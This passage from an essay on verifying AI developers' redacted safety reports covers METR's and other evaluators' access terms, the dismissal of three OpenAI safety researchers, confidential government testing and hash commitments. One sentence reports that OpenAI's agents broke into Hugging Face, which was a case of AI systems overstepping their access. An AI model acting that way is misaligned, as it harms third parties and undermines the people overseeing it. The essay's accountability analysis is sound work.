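OpenAI's terms for the Sol evaluation deserve more suspicion. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, because METR had received sensitive information. A security team might check a draft only for dangerous details, but a communications team is also responsible for the company's reputation. METR's disclosure at least lets readers take this into account.

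METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public text, and the report opens with a one-sentence attestation that, except where noted, they redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. But each company could leave the project without explanation until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

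METR is unusually frank in saying that it needs strong working relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. The admission makes METR more credible, but it also shows that a reviewer with no financial stake in a company can still have reasons to be lenient with it.

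Reviewers had less freedom during a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The two groups could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not judge their importance. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

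On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which are a clear improvement. Apollo can say which questions it couldn't assess and how redactions limit its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides a "formal attestation". The company would then be vouching for the reviewer's evidence, the reverse of the usual arrangement. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal, which would be informative.

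Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The projects are short, and the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat and face limits on whom they can talk to. None of the assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI describes this as a first phase. Companies have good reason to worry that assessors could carry secrets to competitors, but that is a reason to restrict what assessors publish or take with them more than what they can examine.

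### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who know where the evidence is and are willing to explain it. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing.

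Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get it removed. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a joint letter in which the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. According to the letter, Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

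OpenAI denies that it dismissed the three for raising safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including keeping its commitment to outside assessors.

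The public can't tell which account is right, because the evidence is confidential too. A company must be able to dismiss a researcher who mishandles secrets, including one who works with outsiders. But the dismissals may make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. If they don't know what the three did wrong, they will find it safest to tell a reviewer as little as possible, and the reviewer may never learn what they left out.

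The whistleblower rules in SB 53 offer limited help because they don't cover reports to an outside reviewer such as METR. It would be more useful for the company to list in advance, in a written agreement, which records and subjects its staff could discuss with a named reviewer. An employee who kept to the list would have a defence, and the company could show that someone had gone beyond it.

METR declined to comment on the dismissals. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy under which staff should not use non-public information to comment on AI companies. Companies would be unlikely to give a reviewer access without such a rule, but it may also prevent the reviewer from sharing evidence that would help settle a public dispute.

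### Governments as confidential readers

A government agency has some advantages over a nonprofit reviewer. Its funding doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, it can employ people with security clearances who know about real attackers, and it can punish leaks more severely. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both tested the company's systems under voluntary agreements. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws.

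Confidential testing works for finding and repairing faults. The British institute saw material that the public could not, including prototypes, internal policies and versions of models with some protections removed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses and met the company weekly. Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI had found.

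In this work, however, the two agencies were helping OpenAI improve its safeguards, which is a different job from judging whether a published safety report leaves out something important. The agreements were also voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could withdraw, much as it could from a project with METR.

By 2026 the US government was also encouraging companies to use private reviewers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. A private group can usually publish more than an intelligence or security agency would. But if its access depends on the company, a political commitment gives the group only limited leverage when the company refuses.

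If a government body checks the withheld test details in secret, someone else has to check its work, because governments have their own reasons to keep quiet. They buy AI systems, want their country's companies to succeed, and may not want to admit that they missed a danger. Members of a legislative committee could read the body's reports in confidence, and a second reviewer could examine a random sample of its decisions.

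More reviewers help only up to a point, because none of them can catch an omission without seeing the evidence for it. Suppose a developer never shows reviewers the evidence for 20% of its important omissions, and each reviewer independently misses 30% of the rest. One reviewer would miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44% of the omissions. Two would miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30², or about 27%. Even a hundred would still miss at least 20%. To do better, reviewers would need the power to search for records themselves.

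An agency can also reveal a good deal about its work without helping anyone build a weapon. It could publish which models it tested, how long it had access, whether the developer refused any request, whether the developer could edit its findings, and whether it agreed with the developer's public conclusion. If an agency won't publish even these facts, the public has to trust the agency just as it would otherwise have to trust the developer.

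### Proving that a hidden document existed

Reviewers and officials often see a document months or years after the developer redacted it, and they need to know that nobody has changed it since. A hash commitment can show this without revealing the text. It uses a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the document changes the whole string. With the widely used function SHA-256, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown long document from its string, or to find two documents with the same string.

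A developer could publish the hash of its full report alongside the redacted version. If it later gave the full report to a court or an auditor, they could calculate the report's hash and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the text had not changed at all since the developer published the hash.

Short passages need an extra step. Suppose the hidden text is "The model scored 71%". An outsider who guessed the form of the sentence could calculate the hash for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which of the 101 results matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number r to the document d and publishes

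c = H(r, d)

where H is the hash function. If r has 128 random bits, the outsider would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ values for each guess. The developer keeps r secret and hands it over with the document when someone needs to check. It can also commit to each redacted passage separately, so that an auditor can verify the one about test scores without reading the one about pathogens.

Publishing a hash of the unredacted text would strengthen the rule in SB 53 that developers keep that text for five years. The law doesn't require a hash, so an official who obtained the text in the fourth year might have to rely on the developer's own records to show that it was the original. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require one either. METR's March review covered a draft that METR expected the public report to resemble, "though not necessarily in exact wording". If METR had published a hash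 of that draft, an investigator could later confirm which text it had judged.

A hash commitment does not prove that a document is true. A developer can publish a valid hash of a false test result, or of a report that omits the most alarming test. If the developer loses the document or refuses to produce it, nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash. The developer could also prepare two versions, one with a score of 58% and one with 71%, publish their hashes in different places, and later reveal whichever version suited it. Requiring a single hash, printed in the public report, would prevent this.

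The technique may be most valuable before a test takes place. A developer could write down its questions, its prompting methods and the score that would count as dangerous, then publish the hash of that plan. After the test, a reviewer with access to the plan could confirm that the developer had not changed it to suit the result, for example by raising the danger threshold. The public would have better evidence of this, and the hazardous questions would stay secret.
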